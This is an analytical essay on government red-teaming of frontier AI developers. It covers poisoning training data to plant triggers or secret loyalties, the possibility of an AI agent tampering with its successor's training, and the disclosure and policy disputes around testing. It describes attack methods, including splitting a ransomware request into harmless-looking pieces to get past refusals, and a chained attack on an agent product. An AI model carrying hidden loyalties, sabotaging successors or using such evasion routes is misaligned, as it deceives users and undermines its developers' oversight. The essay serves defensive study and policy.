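A red team that attacks a finished model assumes it is the model the developer meant to build. If an intruder or dishonest employee had secretly changed the model during training, it could still pass every test. To find out whether someone could make such a change, a red team has to attack the developer's networks, employee accounts and training data.

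### How a model can be corrupted before anyone tests it

The term "AI integrity" comes from information security, where integrity means that nobody has tampered with a system, confidentiality means that its secrets have not leaked, and availability means that it keeps running. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention in AI. Companies attend to availability because outages immediately cost them money, and researchers have seriously studied the theft of model weights, but there is no comparable work on who might tamper with a model and how to stop them.

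They distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests usually reveal it. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker, in one of three ways.

- **Systematic bias:** the model favours one side, such as the Chinese Communist Party, whenever a related subject comes up. Testers can find this by asking enough political questions.
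- **Planted trigger:** the model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to hit on it.
- **Hidden loyalty:** the model looks for chances to help a particular person or government and conceals this from its users. It needs no trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the skill and awareness to scheme for an attacker, but might soon have both. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train basic secret loyalties into models with published weights, and that black-box audits can miss them. But an attacker who wanted disloyalty on one subject might get a model that misbehaved everywhere, which testers would notice. Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry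 about secretly loyal AIs* describes a similar effect in an experiment where models trained on insecure code became malicious in general, even endorsing violence.

Most of these attacks work through training data. An outsider can put harmful material on public websites and hope a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and the text gave users a way around R1's safeguards. An insider can be more precise by altering the private datasets that companies use in the later stages of training, and may also be able to study the company's filters and write data that will pass them.

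Even a very accurate filter gives limited protection against poisoned training data. In an Anthropic experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes. At 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), those documents total 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287.5 million tokens. That is still only about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token dataset, the size Banerjee and Aarne assume for a frontier model. Their calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, but the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion.

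Examining the finished model doesn't reliably reveal a hidden goal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a test in which researchers planted one in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had access to the weights and training data, and a team that could only query the model failed.

Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicise them. Companies take the threat seriously. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can turn coding agents against their users.

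### Banerjee and Aarne's two-part exercise

Banerjee and Aarne want the federal government to fund periodic exercises in which expert teams try to compromise models at frontier companies. The Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies would set up the two-part programme.

1. **Infrastructure:** teams from the intelligence agencies try to gain unauthorised access to a developer's training data, computing clusters and development systems.
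2. **Models:** specialist security firms, such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research or Trail of Bits, start with an assumed level of access and try to sabotage or subvert a model.

A real attacker would usually have to break in and then corrupt the model, although somebody who poisons public data can skip the break-in. Banerjee and Aarne separate the two jobs because few teams can do both. Intelligence teams know how to get into a defended network but usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while the specialist firms may lack a spy agency's skill at covert operations. Separating the jobs also means that the second can go ahead even if the intelligence team never gets in, so the developer still learns what a dishonest employee could have done.

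Sinha and colleagues, who want to merge AI and cyber red teams, point out that individually safe components can fail when they interact. Separate exercises can also give a misleading result. Suppose the intelligence team reaches a data store for 40 minutes before security staff remove it, while the specialist firm assumes a month of access. Both teams could report success even though no real attacker could have corrupted the model that way. The simplest remedy is to run the break-in first, then include a round that limits the specialists to the access and time the intelligence team obtained.

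The specialists would attack isolated computing clusters, replicas of the training process and representative checkpoints, because attacking a live training run could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing.

The first rounds give the attackers every advantage, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds take these advantages away until the defenders can detect and block the attack. The point at which the defenders start to succeed indicates the minimum defence a developer needs.

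Starting with the strongest attacker also makes up for a limit on what a red team can imitate. Banerjee and Aarne separately recommend voluntary NIST security standards at three levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
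| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to 1,000, over several years | Close to $1 billion |

A level 3 attack would be too expensive for any exercise. Organisers can instead give a small team the inside access that a state might spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars obtaining, and observe what the team does with it.

The programme would begin with one or two major companies as volunteers, to refine the method and build trust. Two or three more could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers that count as critical infrastructure or that have federal contracts above a certain value, which Banerjee and Aarne do not specify. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies.

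Elsewhere, the paper lists five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If three to five companies had already volunteered, making participation compulsory would add at most two from that list. It would mainly stop the volunteers from leaving after an embarrassing result.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is training a model to write code, and a specialist firm tries to plant a trigger by altering the data for the final stage of training. To keep the exercise harmless, the trigger only makes the model add a meaningless comment to its code. In each round the firm attacks five test copies. The organisers mix in five untouched copies so that the defenders can't do well by calling every model corrupt. The numbers are invented.

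| Round | Attacker's access | Attacks blocked | Trigger planted, defenders noticed | Trigger planted, defenders missed it | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can change the data alone, knows the filters, has eight weeks | 0 | 0 | 5 | The present defences would not stop a well-informed insider |
| 2 | As round 1, but doesn't know the filters | 1 | 1 | 3 | Keeping the filters secret helps but isn't enough |
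| 3 | As round 2, but a second employee must approve each change | 3 | 1 | 1 | Approval by two people stops most attacks |
| 4 | As round 3, but has only two weeks | 4 | 1 | 0 | Secret filters, two-person approval and removing intruders within two weeks are enough in this test |

The organisers removed the attackers' advantages in a fixed order, so they can't yet tell the company whether it needs all three measures. A fifth round could restore the attackers' knowledge of the filters and keep the other two limits. If the defenders still did well, the company might not need to keep its filters so secret. That would be useful to know, because Banerjee and Aarne concede that dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams makes the work less productive.

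Five attempts are also too few to show that the defences are reliable. Defences that missed 45% of attacks would still have about a one-in-20 chance of catching all five. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the defenders would have to catch 59 attempts in a row. False alarms matter too, because if the defenders wrongly flagged two of the 20 untouched copies, a company using the same checks would sometimes send its engineers to search clean data for poison.

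The same attackers shouldn't play every round, because people who learn how the filters work in round 1 will still know in round 2. The two-week limit in round 4 relies on a defence that the infrastructure exercise needs to confirm. If the intelligence team went unnoticed in the company's network for six weeks, the company wouldn't yet have that defence.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The precedent for the proposal is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise that the Pentagon held from June 9 to 13, 1997. According to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, declassified briefing slides from the military's Joint Staff, it was the first large exercise to test the response to an attack on American information systems.

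The slides describe two phases. In the first, the attackers simulated the disruption of electricity and emergency telephone services in places such as Chicago, Detroit and Los Angeles, based on weaknesses the organisers had assessed. In the second, they actually broke into military computers. Their priority targets included the National Military Command Center and the headquarters responsible for the Pacific, space and transport. They changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service, using only commonly available hacking tools.

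*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes how an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies. Newly released records revealed a third phase that included physical attacks. Participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking sites. Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

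Many of the findings were about organisation. The Pentagon had no structure for coordinating its defence, little ability to detect an attack and great difficulty working out who was responsible. An AI developer could have similar problems. If an engineer found altered training data on a Friday night, someone would need the authority to stop an expensive training run.

### Whether the exercise led to Cyber Command

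Banerjee and Aarne write that the findings "directly catalyzed" the formation of what later became US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyberspace operations. They cite Martelle, who makes much the same claim, but the chronology supports a weaker one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1997 | Eligible Receiver 97 |
| February 1998 | Solar Sunrise, a series of real intrusions into military computers |
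| December 1998 | The Pentagon sets up a joint task force to defend its networks |
| 2004 | The Pentagon splits the task force's successor into defensive and offensive organisations |
| 2008 | An intruder gets into classified and unclassified military networks |
| June 2009 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates orders the creation of Cyber Command |
| May 2010 | Cyber Command begins work |

The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) names both the exercise and Solar Sunrise as the main events behind the 1998 task force. Solar Sunrise was an embarrassing real attack that confirmed what the exercise had found. The FBI traced it to two 16-year-old boys in California, and Israeli police later arrested another hacker for his part in it.

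Cyber Command was created almost 13 years after the exercise and had several other causes. In *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, Warner describes a 1995 RAND tabletop exercise, the Moonlight Maze intrusions, and reforms by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Modest successes by the two organisations formed in 2004 then helped persuade Gates to put them under one commander. Gates also took the 2008 intrusion as a warning, according to U.S. Cyber Command (2020). The command's official history, *Our History*, credits the 1997 exercise with raising awareness.

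The exercise therefore helped to create a task force that became part of Cyber Command after several reorganisations. That is impressive for five days' work, but an AI exercise is unlikely to produce a new institution without further pressure, perhaps from a real attack.

The 1997 exercise is a weaker precedent for attacking private companies. The NSA team broke into military computers but only simulated attacks on power and telephone networks. The exercise showed that a government can safely attack its own live systems, but it did not show whether an intelligence team could safely do the same to a company's.

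### What a test copy can't show

Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, the enormous dataset a model first learns from. Later training may remove the poisoned behaviour, so a realistic test would have to run the whole training process. If the behaviour survived in a real model and proved hard to remove, the developer might have to start training again, which they call "financially catastrophic".

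Small models are the obvious substitute for large ones in these tests. Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes, which gives some reason to think that tests of simple triggers would carry over to larger models. But a small model may be incapable of the scheming that a hidden loyalty requires, so a clean result would be little evidence that a larger model is free of one. This gap is serious because an attacker can poison public data without getting inside the company.

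Even a good copy of the later stages may be too tidy. A working company accumulates forgotten accounts, contractors' logins and undocumented shortcuts, which engineers might leave out of a copy. The staff who defend the copy also know that an attack is coming. Banerjee and Aarne say they aren't confident that test copies are realistic enough.

The infrastructure team could recover some of that realism by attacking the live network, as long as it changed nothing that a model would learn from. It could leave a harmless marker file next to the training data to prove that it had got there. The company could also test its live filters by planting known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. Before training began, a separate check would have to remove any samples that got through.

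### Letting an intelligence agency in

A developer has good reason to hesitate before inviting an intelligence agency to attack its network. The agency's team would learn where the company's defences were weak and might see unreleased research or customers' data. The NSA has also said it wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta reported in August 2026, which may make companies wonder whether a security exercise would stay limited to security.

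Strained relations between a developer and the government are an obstacle too. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes growing tension between the administration and Anthropic, which has raised concerns about how the military would use its AI. A company in such a dispute might fear that officials would use an exercise's findings against it.

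Written limits on the exercise would address some of the developer's fears. The developer could place an observer with the team and keep the power to stop the exercise. The agency could promise to hand over every flaw it found, delete any company data and keep the findings from officials who buy AI or investigate the company. If a developer still refused, a private firm with security clearances could attempt the break-in, though it would probably imitate a foreign intelligence service less convincingly.

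A voluntary exercise also cannot easily test a company's own leaders, because they would normally agree its terms and know when it was taking place. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a threat because executives can override security controls and explain away unusual access. An independent board committee could approve a round in which the attacker has a senior executive's permissions, without telling anyone in management.

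They also list misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, because a model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training. Companies already use models for such work, so in at least one round an AI agent should carry out the attack, with the same permissions as the company's coding agents.

### Who pays for damage

Test copies limit the harm that the specialist firms can do, but the infrastructure teams may attack real networks. The proposal has no rule on who would pay if a team accidentally stopped a training run, exposed customers' data or left a vulnerability that a criminal later used.

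If an exercise caused losses, the developer would find it hard to recover them from the government. Federal law shields agencies from many claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, and agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation unless Congress has authorised it. The agency and the developer should therefore agree on a maximum payment in advance, with money set aside for it. Many developers train models on cloud companies' computers, so those companies would also have to consent to the exercise.

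The law is also unclear about dishonest employees, whom the specialist firms would often imitate. Banerjee and Aarne note that the Economic Espionage Act applies where a foreign government is involved. Otherwise prosecutors would probably rely on the main federal computer-crime law, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court decision on whether it covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model. A written authorisation should name each tester and describe what that person may change.

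### Exercises held so far

As of December 8, 2026, no government exercise of the kind Banerjee and Aarne propose appears to be public, though agencies could have held one in secret. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum allows for joint red-team exercises with willing companies. On December 8 the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The published statement doesn't mention an exercise.

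A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young would have the NSA write a security playbook with AI developers, SC Media reports. The playbook would cover stolen model weights, insider threats and espionage that could make AI systems less reliable. A red team could check a company's defences against the playbook, but writing it doesn't test whether those defences work.

The nearest known exercise targeted the government's systems rather than a developer's. An American official told Finley that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to test highly secure government systems, and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing this to the head of the NSA. But the official said the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the weaknesses in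 that time. A report on an exercise against a developer would also need to distinguish between finding a weakness, getting in through it and altering a model.

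## Reporting the findings and acting on them

A red team's findings reduce risk only if they reach people who can act on them. The developer needs enough detail to fix the fault, while a hospital choosing a product needs to know how serious the fault was and whether the fix worked. Anyone reporting a finding also has to consider what a criminal could learn from it.

### One finding from discovery to closure

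Suppose a CAISI team is testing an unreleased coding model. The model refuses a direct request to write ransomware, the software criminals use to lock a victim's files. A tester then asks for the program in pieces, describing each as part of a backup tool, and the model writes them all. The example and its figures are invented.

A second tester tries to reproduce the result using only the written record and a new account, and succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts. A malware specialist assembles the pieces on an isolated machine to confirm that the program locks files.

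The team then rates the finding's severity based on the possible damage, the skill the attack requires, how reliably it works and how much the model adds to what a criminal could find elsewhere. With a 35% success rate, an attacker who tries five times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The team rates the finding as high severity and tells the developer's security contact the same day.

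Disclosure deadlines are harder to set for AI flaws than for ordinary software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after first reporting it to the vendor, even if there is no patch. That gives vendors a reason to hurry, but Sinha and colleagues compare many AI flaws to Spectre, a class of processor flaws that the industry can't fully remove. Engineers instead block known attacks, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence.

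CAISI could therefore give the developer two weeks to block this attack, perhaps with a monitor that checks whole conversations instead of single requests, and three months to look for a more lasting fix. If the model is due for release within two weeks, the developer would have to block the attack by the release date.

For the retest, CAISI's testers repeat the original prompts and try new wordings, because a filter may block only the old ones. They also ask for ordinary backup software to check that the model still helps honest customers. If all 60 new attacks fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be almost 5%.

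The same attack may work on other companies' models. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unpatchable flaw as a class and listing each working attack separately. CAISI could then close its entry for this attack after the retest but keep the class open and warn other developers about it. It should warn developers that plan to publish a model's weights before they do so, because they can't fix copies that others have downloaded.

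### A sample report form

A single form can follow the finding through all these steps.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 2027-014, found February 3, 2027 |
| System | Coding model, pre-release build 6, with the safeguards planned for customers |
| Testers and access | Two testers with ordinary accounts |
| Threat model | A criminal with basic programming skills and one week |
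| Finding | The model refused to write ransomware but supplied it in pieces |
| Attempts and successes | 7 of 20 in the repeat test |
| Confirmation | A specialist ran the program on an isolated machine, where it locked test files |
| Severity | High: serious harm, little skill needed, fairly reliable |
| Other systems exposed | Two of four other models; CAISI told both developers on February 5 |
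| Developer told | February 3; receipt confirmed the same day |
| Deadlines | February 17 to block the attack; May 3 for a lasting repair |
| Response | A new monitor reads whole conversations |
| Retest | February 18: 0 of 60 attacks succeeded; the model refused 2 of 50 ordinary requests |
| Limits | Testers used only English |
| Status | This attack closed; the wider class open |
| Who may see it | Prompts: the developer and the testers. Type of attack: other developers. Summary: the public, after release |

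The testers should decide when to close a finding, because the developer has an incentive to close it early to avoid delaying a launch. If the developer chooses not to fix the fault, the form should name the executive who accepted the risk.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, partly to make the flaws easier to reproduce and rank. It also calls on developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Finally, it proposes better infrastructure, such as a coordination centre, to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would then no longer have to find and persuade five security teams.

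### Four audiences

| Audience | What it needs | What proposals would give it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The full record, quickly | A report on the results under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill; private notice under coordinated disclosure |
| Other agencies | Results, methods and limits | Results within 30 days under the rescinded 2024 memorandum; assessments sent to White House offices under Obernolte's bill |
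| Other companies | The type of attack and how to detect it | Warnings through an AI-ISAC or a disclosure centre |
| The public | What the team tested, how serious the result was and whether the repair worked | Reports where appropriate under MITRE's plan; publication at the director's discretion under Obernolte's bill |

Banks and electricity companies already warn each other about attacks through information-sharing centres like the AI-ISAC that MITRE proposed. The 2025 AI Action Plan would have the Department of Homeland Security lead one for AI, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. It would serve critical infrastructure, so both a hospital and the company that made its AI tools could hear about a new attack on those tools.

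Developers already share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three kinds of information members share: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. It warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty, and against deadlines too short for proper analysis.

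The first warning is sensible, because companies would share fewer early suspicions if each one could become a regulatory filing. But a voluntary exchange also lets a company hide an embarrassing flaw from its rivals. A government programme can avoid this problem for the flaws its own testers find, by sending out anonymised warnings through the AI-ISAC.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposed Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would give agencies independent results for comparing products, which warnings about attacks don't provide. The results would also have to include the version tested, the safeguards in use and how much effort the testers made. If developers could choose which results to submit, the clearinghouse would be little more independent than their own reports.

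In July 2026 the White House and private companies launched another clearinghouse, this one for cyber vulnerabilities, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A flaw that an AI model finds in a web browser would clearly belong there. A jailbreak is a less clear case, and discriminatory answers almost certainly would not belong.

Sinha and colleagues oppose creating separate disclosure centres for AI. Their argument is good for security flaws, since the existing centres already know how to reach software vendors and could hire AI specialists. A new body would be more useful for faults such as bias, which software-security teams have little reason to handle.

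### The dispute over secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a finding can help attackers, and it can help them for longer when nobody can fully fix the flaw. Companies are also likely to share more information if they trust officials to keep it private. For similar reasons, Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of exercises against developers' systems.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If an agency reports only that a model passed, outsiders can't tell how long the testers spent or how they counted unclear results. Buyers can't compare products, and other researchers may pay to repeat the same tests.

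Much of this conflict disappears if a report separates the result from the instructions. A good example is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI's joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute on a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. The testers ran the model ten times against a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

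The report also explains the limits of the test. The network had no active defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. A company's security manager can learn from the report that a small, weakly defended network is at risk once an attacker has initial access, while a criminal learns very little about how to carry out the attack.

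The figures for American models are less useful to a purchaser. The most capable ones reached 28.5 steps on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but the text doesn't name them. The testers also turned off the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the figures don't show what an ordinary customer could get.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came as concern grew that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing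 models and working with other agencies.

Security may not have been the only motive. According to the newspaper's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department had removed, without giving a reason, a website section about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

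The halt was only partial. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. NIST also lists a later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

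All three of those assessments were of Chinese models. Confidentiality explains this better than the fear of helping attackers does. American developers give CAISI unreleased models under private agreements, while a Chinese company whose weights are public has no such agreement. The fear of helping attackers would be a reason to withhold these reports too, because anyone can download the models and use what a report reveals about their weak safeguards. Even if confidentiality is the reason, a purchaser who reads only these reports will learn about the faults of Chinese products and little about those of American ones.

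Congress began asking questions in June, earlier than the Associated Press's account suggests. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

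On August 13 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to justify the block on reports and gave him until September 1 to reply. Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the 2025 Action Plan, CAISI was to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The key findings on GLM-5.2 fit this complaint, since they cover its general and cyber abilities, biological questions and resistance to attacks but not censorship.

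Neither lawmaker asked for working jailbreaks or classified tests. CAISI could satisfy most of both requests with reports like the one on Kimi K3.

Officials have also resisted disclosing the rules of the wider testing programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project. The non-profit had sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September.

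### The unpublished CAMLIS report

Government findings had gone unpublished before. According to The Decoder, *Wired* reported in August 2025 that the results of the October 2024 CAMLIS exercise, which produced 139 new ways around AI safeguards, had stayed private for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms part of this account, saying that the testers' report "was never published". The post dates this to January 2025, the month the administration changed, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

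There is good evidence that the report went unpublished, but weaker evidence about the motive. The participant implies a political reason without claiming to know who made the decision. Kennedy and colleagues discussed the exercise in an October 2025 paper but attributed it only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST did publish Amironesei and colleagues' report on its wider ARIA pilot, so it didn't suppress everything connected with the programme.

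There may have been good reasons to withhold some of the 139 attacks until the systems' owners had dealt with them. Those reasons wouldn't justify withholding everything, because NIST could have published the testers' assessment of its own list of AI risks without exposing any product to attack.

### What can follow a bad result

When a test reveals a serious danger, the developer or the government has four main options.

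- **Fix:** the developer repairs the fault and the testers check the repair. This is usually enough if there is time to do it before release.
- **Staged release:** a small group gets the model first. This suits a model that can find software flaws, because defenders can use it to repair their systems before criminals have it.
- **Delay:** nobody outside gets the model until the developer has done more work or testing.
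- **Refusal:** the developer doesn't release the model, or the government forbids it. This makes sense when no available safeguard reduces the danger enough.

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because it judged the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to repair a model.

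Companies seldom specify in their own safety policies which option they would choose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and the policies often left unclear who would make the final decision.

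The study favours rules that pair a level of danger with a required level of protection. If a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, for example, its safeguards must withstand a specified test, and if they can't, the company pauses development or release. Some discretion is reasonable because nobody can foresee every result, and a company may not do what it promised in writing. But vague promises weaken the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

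### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The Trump administration intervened in several American model releases in 2026. The Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the fullest account of the June cases.

| Date | What officials did | What the company did | Government test result given as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
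| Mid-June | Barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Took both models offline, days after launch | None reported |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol | Released it to about 20 customers that the administration had approved | None reported |
| June 26 | Lifted restrictions on Mythos 5 | Gave it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers; Fable 5 stayed offline | None reported |
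| September | Asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute | None; the request was about who tested first |

Only the June cases restricted access for customers. Deccan Chronicle and Stan covered the September request, which officials reportedly reversed by October.

Officials had grown more worried about cyberattacks since Anthropic warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was skilled at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold.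 It accepted a phased release because the model might still pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

Nothing in the public accounts shows that a federal red team found a particular danger, though officials may have had classified results that the accounts don't mention. In the Fable case, some of the research under discussion came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of that research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. The new voluntary testing framework was supposed to inform such decisions, but the restrictions came before it was ready.

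In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the latest frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve releases by private companies. Both statements could be accurate if officials approve customers rather than releases, though the effect on developers would be much the same.

Representative Lori Trahan, whose own bill would let a regulator block dangerous models, objected to how officials had made these decisions: "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials who fear an imminent attack may have to act before testers finish, and a temporary limit does less harm than a ban. They can still give their reason in writing, set a date for reviewing the decision and specify what the developer must change.

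Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", but the letter's reported wording doesn't identify the fault or the repair. A public summary based on the form above could have identified both without revealing how to carry out an attack, and given Stamos and other critics a specific claim to check.

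## Judging whether red teaming lowers risk

A red team can find a flaw, report it and confirm the repair without making anyone safer, because attackers may find another way in or switch to a different model. The case for red teaming rests on four claims, and the evidence for them gets weaker from the first to the last.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testing finds flaws | Confirmed flaws that the developer had missed | Strong |
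| Developers fix those flaws | Dated repairs that testers have checked | Fair: real repairs, mostly described by the companies that made them |
| Repaired systems resist later attacks | New attackers need more effort or fail more often | Mixed: large gains for some products and subjects, small ones for others |
| Fewer people come to harm | Fewer incidents than there would have been without the testing | No direct evidence |

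People often use evidence for one claim to support another. For example, the results from CAMLIS and GAO's covert test support only the first claim.

### The charge of "security theater"

In January 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University questioned whether red teaming achieved much beyond finding flaws. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they reviewed six public exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on who should test, what testers should look for or what should happen afterwards. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", a display of safety that reassures people without protecting them.

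The six exercises covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON in 2023. Each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so Feffer and colleagues accepted the first claim, but they had doubts about the follow-up. None of the exercises led a developer to withhold its model, and only half produced published examples of the harmful behaviour. Developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they had dealt with the problem. Feffer and colleagues suggested that conflicts of interest might stop a company's own team from ever recommending against a release, while outsiders who might do so had no power to block it.

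The release of all six models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer that has repaired a fault may have no reason to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledged that they could see only what companies had made public. But the most serious part of the complaint was that outsiders could not tell whether a fault had been repaired well or neglected.

Microsoft's red team responded to scepticism about the practice a year later in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which drew eight lessons and described how the team imitates real attacks on whole products instead of relying on benchmark scores. Experience with 100 products is good evidence that red teams find flaws, but it doesn't show how well the repairs held. Majumdar and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, calling red teaming only a small part of the toolkit AI safety needs. OpenAI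 and Anthropic answered more directly by describing what government testers had found and what the companies had changed as a result.

### Flaws found and repaired in 2025

Both companies published their accounts on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

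CAISI's testers first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. They reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. A team that knew only software security might have recorded the two flaws as harmless, which supports the argument by Sinha and colleagues for combining AI and cyber red teams. OpenAI's own testing had evidently missed the problem, and customers already had the product.

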